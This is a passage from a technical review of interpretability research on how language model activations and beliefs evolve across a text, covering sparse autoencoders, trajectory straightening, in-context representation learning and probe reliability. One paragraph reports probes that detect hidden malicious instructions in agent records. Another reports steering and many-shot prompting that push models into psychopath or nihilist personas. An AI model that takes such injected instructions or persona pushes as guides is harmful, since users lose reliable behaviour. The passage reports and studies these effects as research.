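This figure measures how well earlier activations can reconstruct the current one, not how well they predict it, because the projection uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones. In a plane, for example, any two earlier vectors that point along different lines can reconstruct every later vector perfectly, even one unrelated to them.

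Each Gemma activation is a vector of 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector. Lubana and colleagues include random directions among their baselines, and the real context explains far more. But activations from any text tend to vary much more along some directions than others, so 500 activations from an unrelated article might also explain a large share. Using an unrelated article as a baseline would separate the effect of the context from the general shape of the activations.

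### The independence assumption in sparse autoencoders

Lubana and colleagues use these observations to criticise sparse autoencoders. Added up over the tokens t of a text, the training objective described earlier is

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ S(fₜ)

In Bayesian terms, minimising this total means finding the most probable feature strengths f, where the penalty S plays the role of a prior. The prior probability of a whole sequence of strengths is proportional to

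exp(−λS(f₁)) × exp(−λS(f₂)) × exp(−λS(f₃)) × …

The product has one factor for each token and none that connects tokens, so the prior treats them as independent. Suppose a feature for Harry Potter is active at 1% of tokens. If tokens were independent, it would be active at two neighbouring tokens only 0.01% of the time. In real text this would happen much more often, because a passage about Harry Potter continues for many tokens.

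Under the same prior, the number of active features follows one distribution throughout the text. The common TopK design fixes this number at K for every token. If later tokens contain more concepts, as Lubana and colleagues infer from the rise in dimension, a value of K that suits the beginning of a text will be too small further on.

Lubana and colleagues also prove a result about autoencoders that reconstruct activations on an m-dimensional manifold with low error. If the autoencoder can use only K features at a time, and K is no larger than m, some neighbouring points must have different sets of active features. The weekday ring, for example, has m = 1. A single active feature can produce only points along one ray from the origin (ignoring the constant offset), and a ray crosses the ring once. Moving around the ring therefore means switching between features, so the features split one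 continuous curve into separate pieces.

How much this matters depends on the budget and on how much else the activation contains. Typical budgets are much larger than 1, but the features for a ring share the budget with features for everything else in the text. Cutting up a curve can still preserve the information about position. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's ten overlapping features for the character count reproduced the curve closely.

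The independence assumption also doesn't force the features to change independently, because activations are correlated across tokens and an autoencoder trained to reproduce them will pick up some of that correlation. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. After a feature became active, later activations continued to point partly in its direction, and the effect lasted longer in real documents than in sequences made of sentences from different documents. Ordinary training therefore doesn't erase continuity, but it doesn't reward an autoencoder for gathering the continuing information into a few features.

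### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which treats each activation as the sum of a predictable part and a new part. An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. A sparse autoencoder then describes the new part, so the assumption of independence applies only there. They acknowledge that the new parts may be correlated too.

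"Predictable" here means that information from earlier tokens was enough to build this part of the activation. It doesn't quite mean that someone could have calculated that part in advance, because the current activation helps choose the weights in the average.

The researchers trained the system on a billion activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with ordinary sparse autoencoders. The predictable part accounted for 74–81% of the reconstruction by length, which they describe as in line with the 80% from the projection test. But the projection test measured variance, not length. The projection retained up to 80% of the variance, whereas the predictable part explained only 11–17% of it and the new part explained 64–66%. A large component that is the same everywhere adds length to a vector without adding variance. Even a system trained with only the predictable part explained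 just 29–40% of the variance, so earlier tokens predict much less than the 80% figure suggests.

In these tests, the full system reconstructed activations about as well as the best ordinary autoencoder, and both explained 79% of the variance on web text. When Luo and colleagues trained all methods on the same number of tokens, Temporal Feature Analysis did worse on Gemma 2 2B, even though its attention layer added about 1.07 billion parameters. It explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for an ordinary autoencoder. Lubana and colleagues say that they did little tuning, and that in Llama the new part often dominated during training until they changed its sparsity rule.

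### "The old man the boat"

A garden-path sentence leads the reader to an analysis that a later word rules out. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" to mean one man. The sentence makes sense only if "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew".

Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences and 50 clearer versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They divided each sentence into its subject, verb and object, averaged the feature strengths over each phrase, and compared the averages. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, the similarities differed greatly between the ambiguous and clear versions, and clustering the tokens matched the misleading reading. With the predictable part, the similarities hardly differed, and clustering linked "man" with "the boat". Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part recovers the correct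 parse.

This conclusion is doubtful because Llama and Gemma compute the activation at each token from only that token and the ones before it, and never change it afterwards. The activation at "man" is therefore the same in "The old man the boat" and "The old man slept", and so is its predictable part. It can't contain the correct parse of both sentences. Lubana and colleagues partly recognise this, since they expect the activation at the verb to leave both parses possible until the object appears.

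The grouping could also come from the averaging. The predictable part at "boat" combines information from earlier tokens, including "man", so the two words should look similar whatever the grammar. Few tokens come before the subject, which may set it apart. This would produce the same grouping in ambiguous and clear sentences, as the researchers observed. Sentences such as "The old man slept by the boat" would help distinguish the two explanations, because "man" belongs with "the old" there. If the predictable part still grouped "man" with the words after it, word order would explain the result better than parsing.

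*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) shows what happens to the mistaken analysis in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Ding used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." At first "the deer" looks like the object of "hunted", but "ran" makes it the subject of a new clause. Ding followed each sentence with the start of another, such as "While the nurse washed the baby", and measured whether the model preferred to treat "the baby" as an object.

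To isolate the effect of the abandoned analysis, Ding compared these sentences with versions that had a comma after the verb and versions that used a verb such as "slept", which can't take an object. On the main set of sentences, the abandoned analysis raised the log-odds of an object in the next sentence by an average of 0.72, which about doubles the odds. This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really was the object.

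Ding then replaced activations to find the source of the effect. When he replaced those at "the deer" with activations from the version with a comma, only 37% of the effect remained on average across nine models, and no measurable effect remained in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. Those later activations instead made the model less surprised by another garden-path sentence, especially when the correction had been more unexpected.

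Both analyses therefore remain available after the sentence, at different positions. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines why models react less than people to the word that reveals the mistake. It concludes that surprise at that word can't fully account for human difficulty with these sentences, no matter how many analyses a model can keep open. A separate process of reanalysis may be needed to explain that difficulty.

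These results complicate the idea of a trajectory, because the newest activation may reflect the corrected interpretation while the model's output still draws on an activation from before the correction. Ding found the same kind of persistence with plain statements. When a text put a meeting on Thursday and then corrected this to Monday, the original statement still multiplied the odds of later predicting Thursday by between about 2 and 10 in eight of nine models. In six of the nine, this influence passed through positions after the original statement, while the other three also drew on the statement directly. A trajectory read from one token per sentence can miss this direct influence.

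Ding also found that models often answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", as people do. But the items that most often got a yes weren't the ones whose abandoned reading had the largest effect on later text. A model's answers to questions can therefore measure something different from how an interpretation affects what it writes next, and the same may be true of ratings of happiness.

### Events in stories

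For stories, Lubana and colleagues calculated how similar the feature strengths were for every pair of tokens. In the predictable part, the tokens formed blocks that seemed to match successive events. Ordinary sparse autoencoders instead tended to group tokens by word, so each "and" was similar to the story's other "and"s wherever they occurred.

To test this on clearer cases, they had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and label the boundaries. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop and types a Python program. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event were much more alike than tokens from different events, but ordinary autoencoders showed little of this difference.

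They also split the activations' movement into slow and fast components with about equal energy. They then compared the patterns of similarities between tokens, with a score of 1 meaning the patterns were identical. The predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow component and 0.18 against the fast one, while the new part scored 0.19 against the slow component and 0.75 against the fast one. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54, respectively, so they contained some of the slow signal.

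Averaging alone would produce much of this pattern. With equal weights, adding a 101st token to an average over 100 would move the average by only about 1% of the difference between the new token and the old average. With learned weights the average can change faster, but it still tends to change slowly. In one story, the predictable part followed a much smoother path on a UMAP plot than the original activations did, with a bend score of 2.8 against 76.9, but most of that smoothness may come from the method.

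Luo and colleagues provide a helpful comparison, because their method makes the averaging explicit. Each feature has a state h, which combines its previous state with its current activity a:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 1, set during training. With λ = 0.9, a feature that stops being active still has 35% of its state after ten tokens. Most features end up with a small λ, but a few have a large one and change slowly. Luo and colleagues point out that the states of these slow features are smooth partly by construction.

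They tested the slow features on a text made of four sentences from different academic subjects. The similarity between token states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the same features before averaging, the difference was only 0.03, so the grouping by subject appeared almost entirely after averaging. The grouping may still be meaningful, since averaging can bring out a weak signal that many tokens share. But it shows what a researcher can recover by combining many tokens, and the model may not combine them in the same way.

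A simpler average can do better on some measures. When Luo and colleagues averaged the features of an ordinary autoencoder with a fixed λ of 0.9, the AUC for identifying the current subject rose from 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.83 for their own method, but the averaged features reconstructed activations badly. A fixed average like this would be a good baseline for the event blocks because it contains no learned prediction.

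*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea, that meaning usually changes smoothly through a text. Its training method encourages a chosen group of features to have similar values at adjacent tokens, as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains. Because this method also rewards smoothness, a smooth path in those features isn't independent evidence that the model's interpretation changed smoothly.

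Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its slow information in one practical case. They had Gemma 2 2B process records of AI agents, some of which had encountered hidden malicious instructions. Probes on fast features detected the instructions best where they occurred, but their performance fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens. Slow features retained more of the signal. Moving activations along the slow features' directions also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether Gemma answered that an attack had taken place.

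### Speakers in a dialogue

Lubana and colleagues also applied their method to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations between a user and an assistant. They took activations from the chat version of Gemma, although they had trained the method on the base version. On a UMAP plot, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and it also arranged them from early to late. The path of a single conversation was again much smoother than with the other methods.

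The transfer to a different version of the model is encouraging. But most of these excerpts contained only one exchange, with the user's text before the assistant's, so a method that tracked only position would also separate most of the speakers. Conversations with many short turns would be a better test, because each speaker would appear both early and late. If the separation were still clear there, the predictable part would have to reflect who was speaking.

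### Changes that only one method detects

The rating method detects only changes in the concepts that researchers ask about. When the girls in the story turn from the stars to a laptop, happiness may stay at the same level even though a new event has begun, so the six ratings could miss the boundary. They would also miss a change of speaker. Because the ratings are taken only at the ends of sentences, they also miss the point in a garden-path sentence where the first analysis fails. Temporal Feature Analysis covers every token and needs no list of concepts, so it can reveal such changes, though researchers still have to interpret them.

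However, following only its predictable part can miss new evidence. In the post-office story, the correct probability that it is Sunday rises from 1/7 to 0.60 if the office is shut, which has a probability of about 0.21, and falls to 0.02 if it isn't. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is again 1/7. The best forecast of the next belief is therefore the present one, and any change in a correct belief comes from what earlier text didn't predict.

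A belief update should thus appear first in the new part of the activation. It can appear in the predictable part only after the sentence about the post office has become context. Someone who treats the smooth path as the model's running interpretation will see the change late and spread over several tokens. A rating taken right after the sentence can show the change immediately, provided the researcher has asked about the day.

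Researchers could combine the methods to test this account. They could train one rating probe on the predictable part and another on the new part, then run both on stories in which a single sentence reverses the mood. If the account is right, the probe on the new part should respond at that sentence, and the probe on the predictable part should catch up over the following sentences.

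## Measuring whether a path is gradual, sudden or straight

Suppose a story begins with odds of 1 to 100 that its narrator is lying, and each sentence doubles those odds. The probability of a lie is about 1% at the start, 24% after five sentences, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The first sentence adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17. On a plot, the probability looks flat at first and then seems to jump, although every sentence supplied the same amount of evidence.

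### Three scales for one update

Under Bayes' rule, each sentence doubles the odds and so adds the same amount, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, to the logarithm of the odds (log-odds). The same ten sentences therefore produce a gradual change in log-odds but a sudden one in probability.

Measuring the distance between activations can give yet another result, because it depends on how a layer represents the belief. If the activation moves along a line in proportion to the log-odds, all ten steps have the same length. If it moves in proportion to the probability, the seventh step is almost 18 times as long as the first. A layer may also represent only which way the evidence points. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes networks that infer a hidden cause from the tokens it produces. After attention, one coordinate showed the direction of the evidence but not its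 amount, so two agreeing tokens would give the same value as one, although they should double the log-odds. Later components and the final normalisation then scaled this value up with the number of tokens observed.

Log-odds is the natural scale for comparing an update with the evidence, but it magnifies errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. The probes for stories had a typical error of 0.09, which is more than the rise from 0.01 to 0.07 over the first three sentences about the narrator, so the update would seem to start late.

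A late rise is also weak evidence that a model began to consider a hypothesis late. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) points out that a small prior produces the same curve. A better sign is a belief that stays below every curve that could explain the learner's later behaviour, and then rises. A reader who was still at 1% after six sentences and reached 56% at the seventh would qualify, since the log-odds would stay flat and then rise by 4.85 at once. We would still have to check the seventh sentence, because a single strong clue can justify a jump, as when the shut post office multiplied the odds of Sunday by nine.

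### An equation for examples and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of this kind to existing language models. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B whether certain statements were things it would say. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges answered in the character of a persona such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The persona would agree with only half of the statements, so the model couldn't succeed by always answering "yes".

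They also steered the model at layer 12 by adding a multiple m of a difference-in-means vector for the persona. Their equation for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the value with no examples and no steering, N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of their evidence. If α were zero, every example would count equally. A value between 0 and 1 makes later examples count for less, as earlier studies of long prompts found.

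The steering term follows from assuming that the model represents the belief linearly. Adding m times a fixed vector then changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt contains. Changing the prior odds in Bayes' rule also adds a constant to the log-odds, so Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a shift in the prior and examples as accumulating evidence. But a fixed piece of extra evidence would also add a constant, so both interpretations of steering give the same equation. The equation can still be used to test whether the effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds.

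The model should favour the persona once the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If, for instance, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of an answer in character without steering is 2% with no examples, 12% with four, 50% with 16 and 88% with 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the crossover from 16 examples to four. It raises the probability from 27% to 73% with nine examples, but only from 2% to 12% with none.

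The researchers call these shifts in behaviour sudden because a small change in steering or prompt length has a large effect near the crossover and very little effect far from it. The equation itself is continuous. A logarithmic axis adds to the impression of a jump, because going from 12% to 88% takes 32 more examples here but spans only about three doublings.

The equation fitted well. For each model and persona, the researchers estimated its four constants from averages at 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. They left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths. The predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted crossovers correlated with the actual ones at 0.97. The same two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B needed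 fewer examples to adopt a persona, but the equation predicted its probabilities equally well. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models accept readily, such as an interest in science.

The test behind these correlations is easier than it looks. Most of the omitted steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fitting, and the probabilities change smoothly, so the test mostly measures interpolation. Predicting the crossover for a new persona from its starting probability alone would be harder.

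Averaging is a bigger problem when following a single trajectory. Each data point is an average over 100 prompts, so if the model switched abruptly in every run, but after different numbers of examples, the average would still rise along a smooth S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues say their equation fits averages better than raw responses. The fit therefore supports gradual accumulation in the average, but the individual runs could be gradual or sudden.

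The additive rule also has limits. With very strong steering, Llama's answers moved back towards 50%, even after long prompts. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that beliefs may be represented linearly only in part of the activation space, or that their steering vectors did not capture the concept.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar curve to models that learn a graph from a prompt, to examine whether they infer the graph's structure or copy recent tokens. An S-curve alone can't distinguish between these, because copying also improves when a prompt contains more to copy.

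### The angle between steps

A path can be gradual and still twist, so straightness needs its own measure. At a fixed layer, let v(t) = h(t+1) − h(t) be the step from one token's activation to the next. The bend is the angle between two successive steps:

bend = arccos( v(t)·v(t+1) / (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t+1)‖) )

A bend of 0° means that the path goes straight on, and 180° means that it turns back on itself.

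The turning angle expected of a random path depends on whether its steps or its points are independent. If the steps are independent, the angle is about 90°, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this baseline for paths through the layers. If the points are independent, the angle is about 120°, because successive steps share a point, and the step away from that point tends to undo part of the step towards it. *Angles between high-dimensional vectors* explains this with a triangle. Three independent random points are all about the same distance apart, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle with corners of about 60°. A path along two of its sides therefore turns by about 180° − 60° = 120°.

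| Path | Average bend |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0° |
| Independent steps (a random walk) | 90° |
| Each point correlates at 0.3 with the one before | about 110° |
| Independent points | 120° |
| Back and forth between two points | 180° |

For the 110° row, we assume that each activation is 0.3 times the previous one plus fresh random noise. Such a path has no lasting direction. It bends 10° less than a path of independent points only because neighbouring activations are slightly alike. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the angle, because the vector cancels when we subtract one activation from the next.

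### Straightening and prediction

*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) proposes that models straighten their paths because straight paths are easier to continue. A model could extend the line to estimate its next activation, then convert that activation into a word. The idea came from vision research, which has found evidence that the brain straightens its response to a video.

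Straightening is the drop in average bend between the first layer and a later one. In GPT-2 XL, the average bend across 8,408 sentences fell by roughly 10° towards the middle layers, but it did not fall systematically in an untrained copy. Larger models straightened more. Straightening also increased with the amount of training text, up to about 100 million words. Sentences with more surprising words had slightly more bend in the middle layers.

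GPT-2 XL's continuations of three-token openings also followed straighter paths than the human originals. Hosseini and Fedorenko considered this perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis. But the model always chose its most probable next token, which tends to produce repetitive text. In their example, it continued "He is a" with "very good player, he is a". Repetition might change how much the path bends, whether or not the model extrapolates.

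The paths still bend too much for literal extrapolation. The plotted sentence averages for GPT-2 XL are roughly between 100° and 130°. If all steps have the same length, repeating the last step predicts the next activation better than assuming no movement only when the bend is below 60°. At 110°, repeating the step gives 2.7 times the squared error of assuming no movement. A model could still extrapolate within a few dimensions where the path is much straighter, but the average bend can't show this. Hosseini and Fedorenko also mention a simpler possibility, that paths become straighter as a side effect of slowly changing context, which benefits prediction.

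Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, tested how long GPT-2's activations keep moving along the same line. He fitted a line to the activations at three successive words and compared its direction with later steps, treating forward and backward movement as the same. At the middle layer, the similarity was 0.44 for the next step and 0.10 for the one after, compared with 0.029 expected by chance. He concludes that the model recomputes each activation from the whole context and doesn't use the trajectory.

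The absolute cosine of 0.44 is weak evidence of continuity, because the chance level of 0.029 is for unrelated vectors, and the fitted line and the next step share an activation. The line points from the first word's activation to the third's, where the next step starts. If the activations were independent, the cosine between the line and that step would be −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value, and the cosine with the following step would be zero. The measured values are close to this pattern, so they may mostly reflect a tendency of the path to turn back. Barenholtz also found almost no correlation (0.044) between the error of the extrapolated line and how improbable the word was under the model. If GPT-2 predicted words by extending such lines, we would expect a much stronger correlation.

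King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that recent bend in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B correlated only weakly with the entropy of the next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The correlation was no more than about 0.15, or about 2% of the variance. They then changed the bend directly by nudging single activations in the middle layers by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation, using 300 random nudges per token. When the nudges stayed in the plane of the two latest steps, those that increased the bend tended to increase the entropy. Nudges in directions unrelated to the path also changed the bend but had no reliable effect on entropy.

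So the model is sensitive to where an activation lies within that plane. It is less clear that the bend itself matters, because changing the bend requires moving an activation, and the later layers respond to the activation's new position. If bend were the cause, the unrelated nudges should have worked too. King and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty on bend. The models' predictions became slightly less uncertain, but their loss on new text did not improve.

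### Word grids, questions and riddles

Hosseini and colleagues examined whether paths straighten as Gemma 2 27B learns from a prompt. In ordinary narrative passages, straightening peaked in layers 15–25 of 46. Shuffling the tokens removed much of it, so it depends on the order of the text as well as its words.

For a more controlled test, the researchers placed 36 common words at random on a six-by-six grid. The prompt was a random walk from each word to one of its neighbours. They inserted a five-word test walk either within the first 64 tokens or near the end of a 1,024-token prompt. No run of four words from the test walk had appeared earlier in the prompt. With the long context, the model gave higher scores to neighbouring words and lower scores to the others, so it had learned which moves were possible.

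The test walks were also straighter after the long context (d = 0.75). Here d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. If the values follow bell curves, a d of 0.75 means a random long-context walk is straighter than a random short-context one about 70% of the time. The participation ratio of the seven-token path, which included two tokens before the test walk, fell by more (d = 1.37). Placing the same test walk once near the start of the long prompt barely changed the straightening (d = 0.007), so copying an earlier occurrence doesn't explain the effect.

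Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening correlated at 0.87 with the gap between neighbours' scores and other words' scores, and at 0.99 with neighbours' scores alone. Each correlation rests on only five averages, so the 0.87 has a p-value of about 0.055. Any two quantities that rise with context length will correlate, so a more informative test would fix the context length and check whether the model predicts the straighter walks better.

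Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hidden four-by-four grid. Each place on the grid had four words with related meanings, and each time the walk reached a place, the prompt gained one of its words, chosen at random. Longer context again straightened the paths (d = 1.16). The researchers also kept some pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt. The model predicted these unseen moves, and their paths straightened too (d = 0.6), which memorised word pairs can't explain.

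But on the grid, a path could straighten without extrapolation. Away from the edges, a random walk is equally likely to go straight on, turn left, turn right or go back, so its average bend is 90°. Activations for unrelated words would start with a bend near 120°. If their arrangement came to match the grid, the bend would fall towards 90° and the dimension towards two. The path would become straighter and the predictions better because the model had learned which words are neighbours, even though the direction of the next move would remain unpredictable.

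A straighter path doesn't always have a lower dimension. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) found that at the ends of sentences, a language model's paths became straighter while their local intrinsic dimension rose.

Straightening also failed to track learning when the prompt consisted of separate questions and answers. Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma eight examples such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", followed by a test question. They analysed only the prompts where the final answer was correct, and measured three parts of each example:

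- The question became much less straight after the first example (d = 2.18), then changed little.
- The line break and "A:" between question and answer became steadily straighter.
- The answer showed no significant change (p = 0.72).

So the part that straightened is the fixed formatting, which is the same in every example. In other tasks, such as counting the colours in a list of animals and colours, the answer again showed no consistent trend. The result for answers is somewhat uncertain because measuring a bend takes three activations and an answer like "Riga" may have only one or two tokens, so the measurement may depend heavily on the tokens around it.

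Hosseini and colleagues also compared multiple-choice riddles on their own with riddles that followed eight solved examples. The examples made the path straighter over the list of choices (d = 1.8) but less straight over the answer (d = 1.0). Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different tasks, and that only some of these straighten the path. Straightening could instead mainly reflect how regularly one token follows another, which would explain the results for both the grids and the formatting. The study tested only Gemma 2 models and included no interventions, so its results can't show whether straightening contributes to any of these predictions.

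### Reading an update from its path

The shape of a path is most useful for showing when the model's interpretation changes. If the log-odds change at a clue in one story but stay level in a version where the clue is neutral, we know when the interpretation changed and by how much. Parts of a single prediction can change at different times. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the source of a list of numbers, the predicted mean settled before the predicted spread.

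Straightness is a poor measure of whether an update is correct. The best forecast of a correct belief's future value is its present value, so the inner product of successive changes in probability should average zero over many texts, as in a random walk. If a probe's reading regularly kept moving in the same direction after a clue, the model would probably be underreacting at first or spreading the update over several tokens.

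The correct path through a single text can bend by any amount. When there are only two possibilities, every belief lies on a line, so the bend is either 0° or 180°. If the clues alternately suggest that the narrator is lying and honest, a model that weighs each one correctly will reverse direction at every clue, whereas one that ignores the signs of honesty will follow a straight path to the wrong conclusion.

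## When the conversation changes the map itself

The measurements so far use the same fitted manifold or trained probe at every point in a text. This works only if the manifold and the meaning of the probe's direction stay the same as the text goes on. But researchers have found that a long prompt can rearrange a model's activations, and that a few turns of conversation can reverse a probe's readings.

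### Three reasons for a changed reading

Suppose a probe measures the cosine of the angle between an activation and Tuesday's place on the ideal weekday ring. The reading is 1 at the start of a text and 0.62 later on. At least three different events could produce this drop:

- Movement. The story has reached Wednesday, so the activation has moved 51.4° along an unchanged ring.
- Rearrangement. The text has introduced a calendar with the days in a new order, and Tuesday now sits where Wednesday used to be. It is still Tuesday in the story.
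- Probe failure. The whole ring has turned by 51.4°, with the days in the same order and at the same distances. It is still Tuesday, but the probe's direction no longer points there.

To tell these apart, we can add a reference sentence for each of the seven days to the later text and compare their activations with the earlier ones. If only the story's date has moved, the seven activations should be roughly where they were. If the days have been rearranged, the distances between their activations will have changed. If the ring has turned, the distances will be the same, but the old probe will misread all seven.

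A probe can also fail when the ring hasn't turned. If Tuesday was always market day in the probe's training texts, the probe may partly detect markets, and a market on a Friday will then raise its reading for Tuesday. Within a conversation, this failure is probably more common than one caused by a turned ring, because a turned ring would also cause errors in the model's later layers, whose weights are fixed.

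### Learning a map from a random walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* that a prompt can rearrange a model's representations of words. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk on a grid of words, as in the straightening experiment described earlier, but with a four-by-four grid of 16 words. They then averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and applied PCA to the 16 averages. After 1,400 tokens, the first two components at layer 26 showed the grid. Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results.

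The researchers scored the model's predictions by the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours. In a later reproduction, this total reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens. The grid has 24 links, so a walk of that length crosses each link about 21 times in each direction. Accuracy began to rise steeply at a context length that grew as a power of the grid's size.

To follow the arrangement itself, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy:

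E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the activations of neighbouring words get closer together. It would also fall if all 16 words collapsed to one point, so the researchers repeated the measurement with standardised activations and got similar but noisier results. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They take this as a sign that the model infers the structure before using it to predict.

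*Belief or Circuitry?* reports a more mixed result for a 16-word ring. The ring became clear in the first two components between 200 and 1,400 tokens, but the normalised energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, instead of falling. The energy covers all the dimensions, so a clear ring in a two-dimensional plot doesn't mean that neighbours have moved together overall.

A new arrangement can coexist with the old one. Park and colleagues also placed the days of the week around a ring in shuffled order and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the calendar ring remained in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, then the new order once it had enough context. A probe for the calendar ring might have shown no change even as the predictions switched to the new order.

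### Copying and mixing

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier and make the same continuation more likely. If "bird" once came after "apple", the circuit makes "bird" more likely after the next "apple". On a random walk, a continuation found this way is always a legal move.

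Arditi switched off the highest-scoring induction heads and previous-token heads in separate tests. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.60 without the top four induction heads and to 0.40 without the top 32. It fell to 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads, but only to 0.85 without 32 random heads. The grid in the plot broke up without the previous-token heads but remained without the induction heads, so the model can have the grid and still predict badly.

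Previous-token heads could produce the grid by mixing each word's activation with that of its predecessor, which is always a neighbour. For example, ten words in a ring might start with perpendicular vectors of length one. Adding to each vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors raises the cosine from 0 to 0.67 between neighbours and to 0.17 between words two apart, and leaves the rest at 0. Because similarity now falls with distance around the ring, the words form a circle, by the same calculation that gave a weekday circle from word counts. The squared distance between neighbours drops to 41% of the average for all pairs, so the relative energy falls as well. Arditi ran one round of such mixing on random vectors for the 16-word grid, and PCA recovered the grid.

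Individual activations fit this account, since those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words. But previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, and Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens, so simple mixing should produce a grid almost immediately. Arditi acknowledges that mixing doesn't explain the delay.

Copying also can't explain the hidden grid described earlier, where Gemma predicted moves between words that had never appeared next to each other. *Belief or Circuitry?* argues for a combination of copying and inference. When its prompts mixed equal shares of walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, the two shapes appeared in perpendicular sets of principal components. The paper argues that copying would give a single blend. But principal components are always perpendicular, and PCA might separate the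 slow patterns of a grid and a ring even if the activations came from simple mixing.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that the new arrangements have little effect outside the walk. They reproduced the arrangements in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The models continued a walk well when it was in their own partly written answer. They did much worse when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although the arrangement was equally clear in both cases.

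They then followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy was around 40% on the four-by-four grid, while some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The activations of the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The rearrangement is therefore partly local, and a measurement at one place in a prompt may not hold a few lines later.

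### Answers that change sides

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no", and ran the model on each question followed by each answer. They recorded the activation at the answer token, then trained a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones. Because they supplied both answers, they could record activations even for answers the model would not have given.

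Their margin score adds up the difference between the two answers to every question:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, which is higher for answers it classifies as true. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question contributes 5. If the conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still contributes 5, so shifts that affect both answers equally don't change the margin. If the two scores swap, the question contributes −5.

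The first test was a short exchange in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model's two scripted replies were deliberately wrong. The margin for unrelated science questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. The researchers concluded that the first probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They retrained it on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to identify the true answer in both cases.

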